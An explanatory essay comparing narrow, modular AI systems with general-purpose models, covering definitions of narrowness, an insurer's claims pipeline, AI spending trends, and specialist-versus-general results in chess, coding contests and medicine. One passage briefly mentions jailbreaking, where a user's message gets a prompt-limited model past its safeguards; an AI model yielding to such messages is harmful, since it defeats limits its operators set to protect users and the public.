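# Narrow and Modular AI as an Alternative to General-Purpose Models

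## Background: one model for everything, or one for each task

Most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now comes as a single model that does many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising contracts, analysing budgets and drafting letters of complaint. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this general-purpose AI and contrasts it with narrow AI, which does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results or playing chess. Narrow AI is older and still in use. The alternative to a single general-purpose model is to build many narrow systems, each for a bounded task, and join them so that a buyer can replace any one of them.

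### The basic vocabulary

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the label "hail damage" or a question into an answer. Most models today are neural networks, which developers train instead of writing rules by hand. They give the network many examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, whenever the output is wrong. The number of parameters is the usual rough measure of a model's size.

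A system is one or more models plus the software around them, and it is what people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software. The difference matters because a company can restrict a system, for instance by blocking certain requests, without making the model inside it less capable.

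Training happens in stages. In pre-training, a developer runs an enormous and varied body of text, images or sound through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on data for a particular purpose, such as a large collection of radiological images, and takes much less computing. It is a common way to turn a general-purpose model into a specialist model, meaning a model for one task or field.

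Most companies that use the leading models send requests to the developer's computers instead of holding a copy themselves. Their software does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another, and they pay by the token. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of a word, according to Financiarul's *Cum pot companiile reduce factura AI cu până la 99%*, a Romanian guide to cutting AI bills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, reading a 2,000-token invoice costs 1.6 cents and writing a 200-token reply costs 0.8 cents. The bill grows if the model reasons at length first, since Anthropic charges for all of that reasoning as output, including the part it does not display. The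 smallest models cost around a hundredth as much.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A developer builds one by giving a model tools, such as a web browser, a memory or access to a company database, and adding software that lets the model plan and act in steps with less supervision than a chatbot needs.

### From one model per task to one for many

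For most of the history of machine learning, developers built a new model for each task. A team that wanted automatic translation gathered pairs of sentences in two languages and trained a translation program. A team that wanted to recognise objects in photographs collected labelled photographs and trained another model from scratch. Each program could do only its own task, so a translation program could not play chess.

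*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) describes the change since then as homogenisation, a gradual merging. Machine learning let people apply the same learning algorithms to many different problems. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, let them reuse the same network design as well. From about the end of 2018, starting with language, they began to reuse the model itself. The paper uses the term "foundation model" for a model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

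An intermediate stage came between training a separate model for each task and using one model for everything. After the arrival of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers began training a network on that collection first and then fine-tuning it for their intended task. *Computer Audition* (2024), a review of AI for sound, traces the same practice in language, where it began with the model BERT, and later in audio. Teams still had one model per task, but many of those models were now fine-tuned from the same network.

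GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, removed much of the need for fine-tuning, so for many jobs nobody had to assemble a dataset or train a model. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2, and could pick up a task from the request alone. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) explains this ability, called in-context learning, in which the user supplies a question and a few worked examples, and the model derives an answer without any training on questions of that sort.

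This suited buyers, who could replace a machine-learning project with a subscription and try out a new use the same afternoon. It also suited sellers, who had large development costs to recover. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same models, points out that developers of foundation models recover their costs only through repeated use. A developer can spread the cost of a general-purpose model over insurers, law firms and game studios, but only insurers will pay for a model that reads insurance claims.

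If a whole field builds on one or two models, a bias in a shared model can appear in every product built on it, and the same people may be disadvantaged by all of them, according to the study. Schneider worries more about power, since a few very large models controlled by a few corporations might displace many small ones.

### An insurer with two ways to handle a claim

A home insurer might receive a form, six photographs and a plumber's invoice from a customer whose pipe has burst. The insurer has to work out what happened, whether the claim is honest, what the repair should cost and what to write back.

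It can send the whole bundle to one general-purpose model, along with the policy and a page of instructions. The model reads the papers, flags anything suspicious, proposes a sum and drafts the letter. Or the insurer can split the work among four components:

- a document reader, which turns the form, the photographs and the invoice into a tidy record of dates, damage and amounts;
- a fraud detector, which compares that record with past claims and returns a score;
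- a cost estimator, which works out a fair price for the repair;
- a letter writer, which drafts the reply from the decision and the policy wording.

Ordinary software passes the record from one component to the next, and a claims handler can inspect it at every step. With a single model, the insurer has one supplier and one system to test, although that system has far more abilities than claims handling needs. With four components, the insurer can replace the fraud detector without changing the rest, but it has four systems to maintain, and an error can go unnoticed at each handover. If the document reader misreads $1,900 as $7,900, the cost estimator may never receive the invoice that would expose the mistake.

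Some insurers already divide the work this way. In July 2025, the German company Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia for one kind of claim, food that spoils when a storm cuts the power, with a limit of 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents. A planner starts the process and a cyber agent oversees data security. Separate agents check that the policy covers the loss, confirm that there was bad weather, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent summarises the results for a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. The agents take less than five minutes. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that overall processing time for these claims fell from around seven days to less than one.

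Those are the company's own figures, and they compare seven agents with overstretched staff working through a queue, so they don't show that seven agents do better than one general model would have. Using seven agents also doesn't mean using seven specialist models, because one general model could fill every role under seven sets of instructions. An insurer can therefore decide separately whether to divide the work and whether to use narrower models.

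Allianz uses more than one design. Its motor-claims staff in Austria have had a single assistant since 2024, the Insurance Copilot, which Allianz presents as a colleague they can ask about difficult cases. In January 2026, Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic, a developer of general-purpose models. The level of human control also varies. A person approves every Nemo payout, but Allianz fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025.

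### Three questions

For one insurer this is a purchasing decision. Whether narrow systems are a serious alternative for AI at large depends on three questions.

A fraud detector that can only return a score cannot write malicious software or talk a customer out of a valid claim, which seems a real safety advantage over a model that can do both. It is less clear how much of that advantage remains once somebody connects the detector to a dozen other components and lets them act together.

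Are they good enough? If the specialist misses frauds that a general-purpose model would catch, few insurers will choose it for its safety.

Even if narrow systems turn out to be safe and capable, the market might not supply many of them. A firm would have to find it worthwhile to build a model that only reads claims, and to make it compatible with other firms' components, while the developers of general models keep adding abilities and cutting prices. Narrow systems could stay scarce because a general model was already available and cheap enough.

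### Where things stand in December 2026

The strongest models on public sale are general-purpose. Anthropic reports results for Claude Fable 5.2 on software engineering, business workflows, chart reading, simulated robotics and a broad exam across academic subjects. It scored 64.9% on the robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version, although Anthropic sells it mainly for technical and office work. The OpenAI and Google models in the same comparison are also general-purpose. However, the product also uses a less capable model, which handles many of the requests about cybersecurity or biology that safeguards flag.

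How companies handle routine work is harder to establish. Press coverage in 2026 describes a turn away from using the biggest model for everything. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest model* (2026) attributes this to cost, reporting that corporate bills have tripled even though the price of a token has collapsed, because agents use so many tokens. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% a year earlier. Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs* reports that many firms have responded by adopting model orchestration, in which software separates planning from specialised execution and sends each task to a suitable model.

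Some firms go further and make their own specialist models. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, lists Thomson Reuters, Cursor, C3 AI, ByteDance, Cisco and Reddit among those exploring deep customisation of existing models. In November the security company Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy Applied Compute, whose platform lets businesses train and run their own models, for $4.5 billion, Inc. Russia reported. In the same article, Chenyu Zhao, co-founder of Fireworks AI, says that sorting documents, extracting information and answering customers often take no complex reasoning, though his company earns its money from adapting and hosting such models. Much of the insurer's work fits his description. In *Bigger AI models aren’t always better* (Mills, 2026), Shane Eleniak, chief product officer of the broadband technology company Calix, compares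 the choice to getting a car repaired by either a very able generalist who has the manuals or someone trained to diagnose and fix that particular fault.

Spending records suggest a slower shift. Ramp, which runs corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, can see what its customers spend on AI. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that the top general models received 69.5% of that spending in October, up from 67.7%. Similarly, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to its most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. OpenAI counts only requests to its own models, so its figures would miss work that moved to a specialist model elsewhere.

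A business that switches to a cheaper model may still be using a general-purpose one. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published in September, the growth in volume came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series, which cost less than the top models but are just as general in purpose. Only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used open-source models, a common starting point for building a specialist. That figure is based on payments to routing platforms, so it misses any firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. A Google executive told Business Standard that most of the company's cloud customers don't need Gemini Pro because the cheaper Gemini Flash is already so capable.

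Purpose-built models are nevertheless gaining adoption from a low base. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Jev, which TypeSafe AI designed for specific business uses, reached a full percentage point of business adoption within a month. The kind of work that businesses pay for is changing too. Engineering teams, which are heavy users of the strongest models, accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The share from customer service and support teams rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian considers their work a good candidate for cheaper and faster models. An insurer's claims department has more in common with those teams than with engineering teams.

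## What makes an AI system narrow

A supplier could call an insurer's fraud detector narrow for any of five reasons. The detector may have been trained only on insurance claims. It may be unable to do anything except score claims, or it may be able to do more but not be permitted to. The supplier may market it only for fraud detection, or it may be a small model. When every team trained its own model for its own task, these properties usually occurred together, so "narrow" could describe them all. Developers now often build specialist models from general-purpose ones, so a buyer who checks one of these properties learns little about the others.

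### Five meanings of one word

Narrow training data, meaning examples of a single kind, is weak evidence that a model has a single skill. Models trained to predict protein structure have also proved useful for predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind to them, and designing cyclic peptides (short protein-like chains closed into a ring), according to Bengio and colleagues. The training objective is even weaker evidence. Some people call language models narrow because they learn largely by predicting the next word. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that would replace people, responds that predicting text well takes many different abilities, so training on this one task produces a general system.

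A model has narrow ability if it can do only a small range of tasks, even when someone tries to get more out of it. A chess program cannot translate a letter, whatever its user types. A model can have narrow ability even if its training data was broad. For example, a developer can take a network trained on millions of varied photographs, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to grade hail damage. A broad purpose doesn't guarantee broad ability either. Companies sold early voice assistants as general helpers, yet Aguirre gives Siri and Alexa as examples of narrow AI.

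Limits on an AI system's permitted actions are set outside the model. An insurer could let a general-purpose model decide small refunds through software that accepts only an amount between $0 and $50. The model could still write a computer program or a sonnet, but the software would reject both. A narrow program can also have broad permissions. For example, an investor could give control of an entire fund to a program that can only trade one company's shares.

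European law defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A company can therefore narrow a product's purpose by editing a document, without changing the software.

That edit can have legal effects. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, explains in its recitals that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. If two factories installed identical cameras, one sold to prevent injuries and the other to speed up the production line, only the first would have a safety function.

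A model's size, measured in parameters, is a poor guide to the range of tasks it can attempt. A small language model will attempt almost any subject, often badly. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, uses one as an example of a system that is general without being very capable. Conversely, a developer with enough weather records could train an enormous network that only forecasts the weather.

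### Where the main definitions draw the line

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform, and contrast it with AI "specialised for one specific function or domain". Yet their examples of general-purpose AI include several models that work within biology, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. They include these models because developers can adapt them to a variety of tasks. By the same reasoning, a hospital model that did ten dissimilar jobs in radiology would be too varied to count as narrow, even though it would be specialised for one domain.

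A stricter rule in use classifies a system by the model it was built from. A model counts as general-purpose if it can do many tasks or if developers can adapt it to do them. It still counts as general-purpose after someone adapts it to a few tasks, and so does every system built on it. A company can't avoid this classification by renaming its product, but the rule puts a fraud detector that can return only a score in the same class as the chatbot whose network it reuses.

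The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models and general-purpose systems separately. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Developers must also be able to build it into a variety of other systems. Under Recital 97, the definition should rest on how a model functions and should distinguish models from systems. A system built on a general-purpose model is general-purpose only if it can serve a variety of purposes. A system that only detects fraud would therefore not be general-purpose, even if the model it was built on were.

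That wording doesn't specify how much generality is significant, so officials use measurements. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a recital under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission's *General FAQ* tests whether training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and whether the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. The computing threshold is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computation Aguirre estimated for leading models in early 2025.

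Both measurements depend on a model's size. A large model that could only summarise court judgments would therefore pass the FAQ's test for general-purpose models, while a small model that answers questions on any subject could fail it. The test is only an aid, though, and the Act's wording remains the definition.

Aguirre distinguishes three properties that people tend to conflate: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre draws them as three overlapping circles. An auction-bidding bot has autonomy but little generality or intelligence, and a small language model has only generality. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems that combine two of the properties have wider uses and carry more risk. Aguirre uses the term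 artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems in the centre, which have high levels of all three, and urges governments to prevent them. Tool AI is AI that falls outside the centre and that people keep under meaningful control.

Tool AI therefore need not be narrow, since a general model that only answers questions can qualify. The diagram is less useful for distinguishing a model's abilities from its permissions. If someone connects a question-answering model to a browser and a bank account and lets it run overnight, it moves towards the centre without any change to its parameters. Aguirre's examples also mix learning methods with trained models. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games, as general-purpose AI. MuZero's learning method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

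Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre distinguishes narrow from general AI by predictability. People cannot foresee the moves of a top chess program, but they know it will only play chess. With a general-purpose model, they cannot be sure even what kinds of things it will do. GPT-4, for example, developed many abilities its trainers had not predicted. This test is practical because a supplier can list in advance the kinds of things a system will do, and someone else can look for any that are missing.

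Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph from May, drops the range of tasks altogether. On Kriuk's definition, a system is narrow if a person has to change it whenever a new context calls for different behaviour. It becomes less narrow as it makes more of those changes itself. Kriuk measures this with an adaptivity index:

adaptivity = (1 − h ÷ h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose to deploy the system on a new task, h_max is the number for a system that specialists tune by hand for that task, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the hand-tuned system's. Suppose the hand-tuned system needs 50 settings, and a second system needs 5 and performs 95% as well. The second system's index is (1 − 0.1) × 0.95, or about 0.86. A third system that matched the hand-tuned system's performance but needed 40 settings would score 0.2.

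By this standard most foundation models are narrow, because people keep rewriting their prompts, fine-tuning them and choosing which documents to give them. A fraud detector that retrained itself every night as fraudsters changed tactics would be less narrow than Claude, even if it could only score claims. Kriuk accepts results like this and treats capability and narrowness as independent. The index measures dependence on people, which matters to anyone who pays for a system's upkeep, but "narrowness" is a confusing name for it.

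The adjustments in Kriuk's index are also hard to count. If a claims handler pastes three worked examples into a prompt, that is a human adjustment under Kriuk's account of prompting. But Kriuk also accepts in-context learning as a way for a system to adjust itself, and the same three examples would qualify. Kriuk calls the index crude and concedes that developers could game it by fixing the settings during training instead.

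### Five hard cases

The definitions disagree most about systems that are broad in one respect and limited in another. Some of these entries apply a definition to a case that its author did not discuss.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | EU law | Aguirre | Kriuk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular-structure predictor | General-purpose | Fails the Commission's test, whatever its size | Narrow | Narrow |
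| General model limited by its prompt to customer service | General-purpose | General-purpose model; the system's status depends on what it can still do | General, with little autonomy | Narrow |
| Coding agent | General-purpose | General-purpose if training took enough computing | Tool AI, if people control it | Mostly narrow |
| Self-driving system | Unclear | Usually fails the Commission's test | Autonomous but narrow | Narrow |
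| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | General-purpose | One general-purpose model | General and capable | Mostly narrow |

Kriuk's column barely distinguishes a protein model from the most capable product sold to the public, so it is of little use for sorting systems by what they can do.

The dispute over whether molecular predictors are narrow is about how finely to divide tasks. A biochemist would call predicting a protein's shape and designing a peptide two different tasks, while an insurer would call both chemistry. No definition here specifies what counts as one task. But AlphaFold 3 cannot draft a letter or book a flight, whatever its instructions, so its ability is narrow within a large field.

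A customer-service prompt limits what a general model is permitted to do, but removes none of its abilities. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which one company designs a chatbot and another company's general-purpose system powers it. The designer might instruct the model to discuss only orders and deliveries. The model will usually comply, but a customer may find a message that gets the model to write a computer program instead. Bengio and colleagues use the term "jailbreaking" for using such a message to get past safeguards and obtain harmful content, such as directions for making a weapon. Software that accepts only an order number and a refund amount is a firmer limit than a prompt because it does not rely on the model's compliance, but it also limits only permission.

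An AI system that specializes in coding can still be general-purpose, because programs can do almost anything a computer can do. If an insurer asks a coding agent for the fair price of a new ceiling, the agent can write a program that gathers prices and calculates an estimate. Bengio and colleagues therefore list Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among general-purpose systems, while Aguirre gives advanced coding assistants as an example of tool AI. These labels are compatible because Bengio and colleagues classify systems by their range of tasks, while Aguirre's category also depends on human control. A model that only completes the line a programmer is typing could have narrow ability.

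A self-driving system has one task but must perform it in a limitless variety of circumstances. It may encounter a mattress on the motorway, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Bengio and colleagues call such an environment an "open-ended domain", where developers cannot anticipate and test every situation. The system's scope is predictable, as Aguirre's test requires of narrow AI, but its behaviour is less predictable.

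Whether a system is narrow also depends on its design. Kriuk classes the software that lets a car recognise its surroundings as narrow, and a network that does only that has narrow ability. Some robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a foundation model that takes images and written or spoken instructions and returns motor commands. A car built on such a model might have abilities unrelated to driving, even though its controls accepted only steering, braking and acceleration.

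Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, share one underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A security researcher might therefore get help from Mythos that Fable's safeguards would block, although the model has the same abilities in both products.

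Neither product is narrow. Fable's safeguards block certain requests and allow everything else, whereas the insurer's refund software allows only an amount. Blocking a list of dangerous requests restricts a general system, but the requests it still accepts are too varied for anyone to list.

### A working definition

From here on, a narrow system is one whose abilities or permitted actions stay within a set of tasks that could be listed beforehand. Ability and permission need separate tests. A tester checks for narrow ability by removing the restrictions and trying hard to get useful work out of the model on unlisted tasks. To check for narrow permission, the tester leaves the restrictions in place and tries to get around them.

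A system's training data, stated purpose and size help predict how it will do on these tests, but they cannot replace testing. A specialist model may still have broad abilities, because fine-tuning can leave older ones in place. The ability test covers the model as supplied. A customer who trains it further may add abilities and would have to test it again.

European lawmakers relied on a similar separation when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's July amendment, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. It covers systems that providers intend for such material and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it because their providers have not installed adequate safeguards. One image generator can therefore be banned while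 another with the same abilities remains legal. Under the recitals, it also matters whether users can foreseeably get round the safeguards, so a nominal restriction would not be enough.

Users may not be able to tell whether an AI system contains a narrow model or a general-purpose one. An insurer's fraud detector, for example, might use a small network trained only to turn a claims record into a score, or it might send the record to a general-purpose model and discard everything in the reply except the number. A claims handler would see the same score either way. But if an intruder broke through the surrounding software, the general-purpose model could start writing code, while the small network could still only score claims.

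## Where specialist models win and where general ones do

The argument for specialists starts from the fact that a network has a fixed number of parameters and its developer can afford only so much training. A general-purpose model spreads both across every subject in its data, while a specialist can devote them to a single task. An essay that O'Reilly republished in 2026 illustrates this with chess. When ChatGPT appeared, it made illegal moves within a few turns of an ordinary game, although Stockfish, a chess program that ran on home computers, had been beating grandmasters for years. The essay also lists language models of about 4 billion parameters that beat much larger ones at searching the web or bargaining over a salary.

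The counter-argument is that few tasks are as self-contained as chess. To check a plumber's invoice, a model needs arithmetic, some knowledge of how a burst pipe damages a ceiling, and an ability to recognize odd wording. A general-purpose model has already learned much of this, and broad training can help a network learn a narrow skill. The developer of a general-purpose model can also spend far more on it than anyone would spend on a model for invoices.

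The obvious way to choose between these arguments is to test specialist and general models against each other. A fair test would use models of the same age, with equal computing power and equal preparation for the task. Published tests rarely meet these conditions, so it matters who chose the model used for comparison.

### Chess, proteins and weather

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. The stronger player's expected share of the points is

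expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

where d is the gap. A lead of 400 points should bring in about 91% of the points.

General models started far behind specialist ones at chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the models tested, OpenAI's o3, had a higher rating than the average chess.com user, whose rating the paper gives as 611. Google acknowledges in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialised programs such as Stockfish would "without a doubt" beat every frontier model (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

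The general models have since become good players, but they still lose to specialists. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against eight chess programs of varying strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned an estimated rating of 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 on the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Their own model, Queen, earned 2697 with only 4 billion parameters. At these ratings, Queen should take about 97% of the points against Sol and 95% against Gemini.

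The playing conditions were reasonably fair, since every model faced the same opponents and the general models reasoned at high effort, but Queen had much more preparation for chess. It joins a small language model to Leela, a network that had already learned chess, and each round of training used roughly 400,000 positions, with Stockfish filtering out bad moves. That advantage is fair if the question is which model plays better, because such preparation is the point of building a specialist.

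Small size and chess training weren't enough to make a model play well. Another chess-tuned language model of 4 billion parameters, C1-4B, lost all 32 of its games and was rated 514. Queen's strength depended on Leela, a component that had learned from chess positions rather than from sentences. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed Leela from an early version of Queen and described the board in text instead, Queen's rating fell from 1782 to 514.

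Protein structure and weather forecasting are the other standard examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chain of amino acids. The same company's GraphCast (2023) takes a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds and predicts the grid for the following days. It beat the leading European forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. AlphaFold was competing with other structure-prediction programs, and GraphCast with a simulation of atmospheric physics. Their results show that specialist models can be excellent at such work, but give little evidence of how much better they are than general-purpose models.

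Medical images offer a more direct comparison. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, which Google adapted from its general-purpose Gemma models. Larger and more expensive models often outperformed MedGemma overall, but on medical image tasks it beat substantially larger general-purpose models.

### Programming contests

The best-known win for general models is in competitive programming. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for secondary-school students. Contestants write programs to solve six problems, each worth up to 100 points. They earn points for each part of a problem by passing hidden tests, and can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

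*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialist model that OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI's engineers took o1, a general-purpose reasoning model, trained it further on hard programming problems and designed a strategy by hand. The system split each problem into its scoring parts, generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved identically on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. A gold medal took about 360. The model would have scored 362.14 with a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50.

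OpenAI then ran a version of o3, its next general model, on the same problems with the normal limit. The engineers gave it each problem whole, sampled 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 395.64. During training, o3 had learned to write slow, simple programs and use them to check its faster ones. This checking performed some of the same functions as the strategy that the engineers had designed for o1-ioi.

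The two models weren't equally matched. o3 was newer and had much more training, and OpenAI tested it after the contest instead of during it. Its training data ended before the olympiad, and a search found none of the problems in that data. Simulated contests from the website Codeforces, which rates programmers much as chess rates players, help to separate the effects of specialisation and age:

- o1, the general starting point, had a rating of 1673.
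- o1-ioi, with its extra training and full strategy, had 2214.
- An early version of o3 had 2724.

Specialisation gave o1-ioi a 541-point lead over o1, the general model at the time. The general model that succeeded o1 then scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi.

People often explain such results with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and argued that building human knowledge of a task into a program helps at first, but general methods that exploit growing computing power win in the end. The hand-designed strategy for o1-ioi fits this pattern well.

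But Sutton's argument is about methods, and general methods can produce narrow systems, as they did in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, judged positions by rules that people had written. Bhaskar and colleagues recount that AlphaZero later surpassed the strongest programs of that kind after learning purely by playing against itself, and that Stockfish eventually replaced its handwritten rules with a neural network. Chess programs no longer needed human chess knowledge, but they remained specialised.

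OpenAI entered the 2025 olympiad with a group of general reasoning models instead of training a custom one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). It used another model and a simple rule to choose among their answers. The best model in the group had recently reached gold-medal standard in mathematics, and OpenAI used it unmodified. The system had the same time and submission limits as the 330 human contestants and finished behind only five of them.

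A year later the margin was much wider. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, scoring 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. The system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 plus a small amount of software that let it use more computation on each problem. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that OpenAI won the division for open-ended problems, in which it had come second in 2025. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the more important limitation is that its opponents were people, and a specialist model might have done just as well.

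*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the chipmaker NVIDIA tuned for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The model scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human's 498.27, in an unofficial run that the organisers did not supervise. The researchers had earlier tested two less tailored versions, Nano-CC and Ultra-CC, against general models, with a single attempt at each problem. Those tests used problems from the IOI, from the ICPC, a contest for university students, and from LiveCodeBench Pro, a public collection of contest problems.

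| Model | Type | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | Starting model | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC | Specialist | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron Ultra | Starting model | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC | Specialist | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | General | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

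GLM 5.2 beat both specialists on all three tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the worked solutions used to train NVIDIA's specialists, beat both on two. Extra training greatly improved the weaker starting model but added only a few points to the stronger one's scores.

Most of Ultra-CC's improvement over its starting model came from search. Specialist training raised its 2025 olympiad score from about 273 points to 304, and a search procedure called GenCorrect then raised it to 502. In each of five rounds, GenCorrect generated up to 200 programs, submitted ten dissimilar ones and used their scores to guide the next round. Engineers can use this kind of procedure with a general model too. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues had already done so with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reached gold standard on the 2025 problems (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*,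 2025).

### Medicine, where the studies disagree

In February 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found that models with 345 million parameters, trained on hospital notes, did substantially better than general models given only instructions and worked examples. By November the advantage seemed to have reversed. That month, Microsoft researchers reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4, with better prompts and no special medical training, beat Google's purpose-built Med-PaLM 2 by a large margin on medical questions.

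GPT-4 was far larger than the hospital-note models, but the tasks also differed. Hospital notes are full of private shorthand, while medical exam questions resemble the textbooks and websites that general models learn from. Something similar happened in finance that year. Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model, BloombergGPT, on a mix of financial documents and general text, and GPT-4 soon outscored it on several public tests of financial language.

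The dispute has since moved to products that doctors use. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models scored higher on a set of 1,000 benchmark items. *Nature Medicine* later published a version of the study.

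Both clinical companies objected. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias. Spichak (2026) quotes UpToDate's complaint that the sample was limited and that nobody could reproduce it. The companies had an obvious interest in objecting, but a reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) also found fundamental flaws in the first version. The same reviewer allowed that the central observation might be "directionally correct".

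Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in June, in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three newer general models. The physicians judged answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had produced them. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, which probably lowered GPT-5.5's score, but OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's.

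This comparison may also have favoured OpenEvidence. The questions came from doctors who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence, and the company ran the survey, although independent researchers analysed it. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. On questions from HealthBench, which OpenAI created, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but its score fell to +14.1. According to Feng and colleagues, the rival study took its real-world questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT and used 12 graders from one institution. In each study, doctors had originally put the questions to the kind of system that won.

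Much of OpenEvidence's advantage may come from the sources it looks up rather than from a specialist model. It draws only on clinical sources, and its largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources. A hospital could also connect such sources to a general model. The general models in the test could search the web, but they received little clinical prompting.

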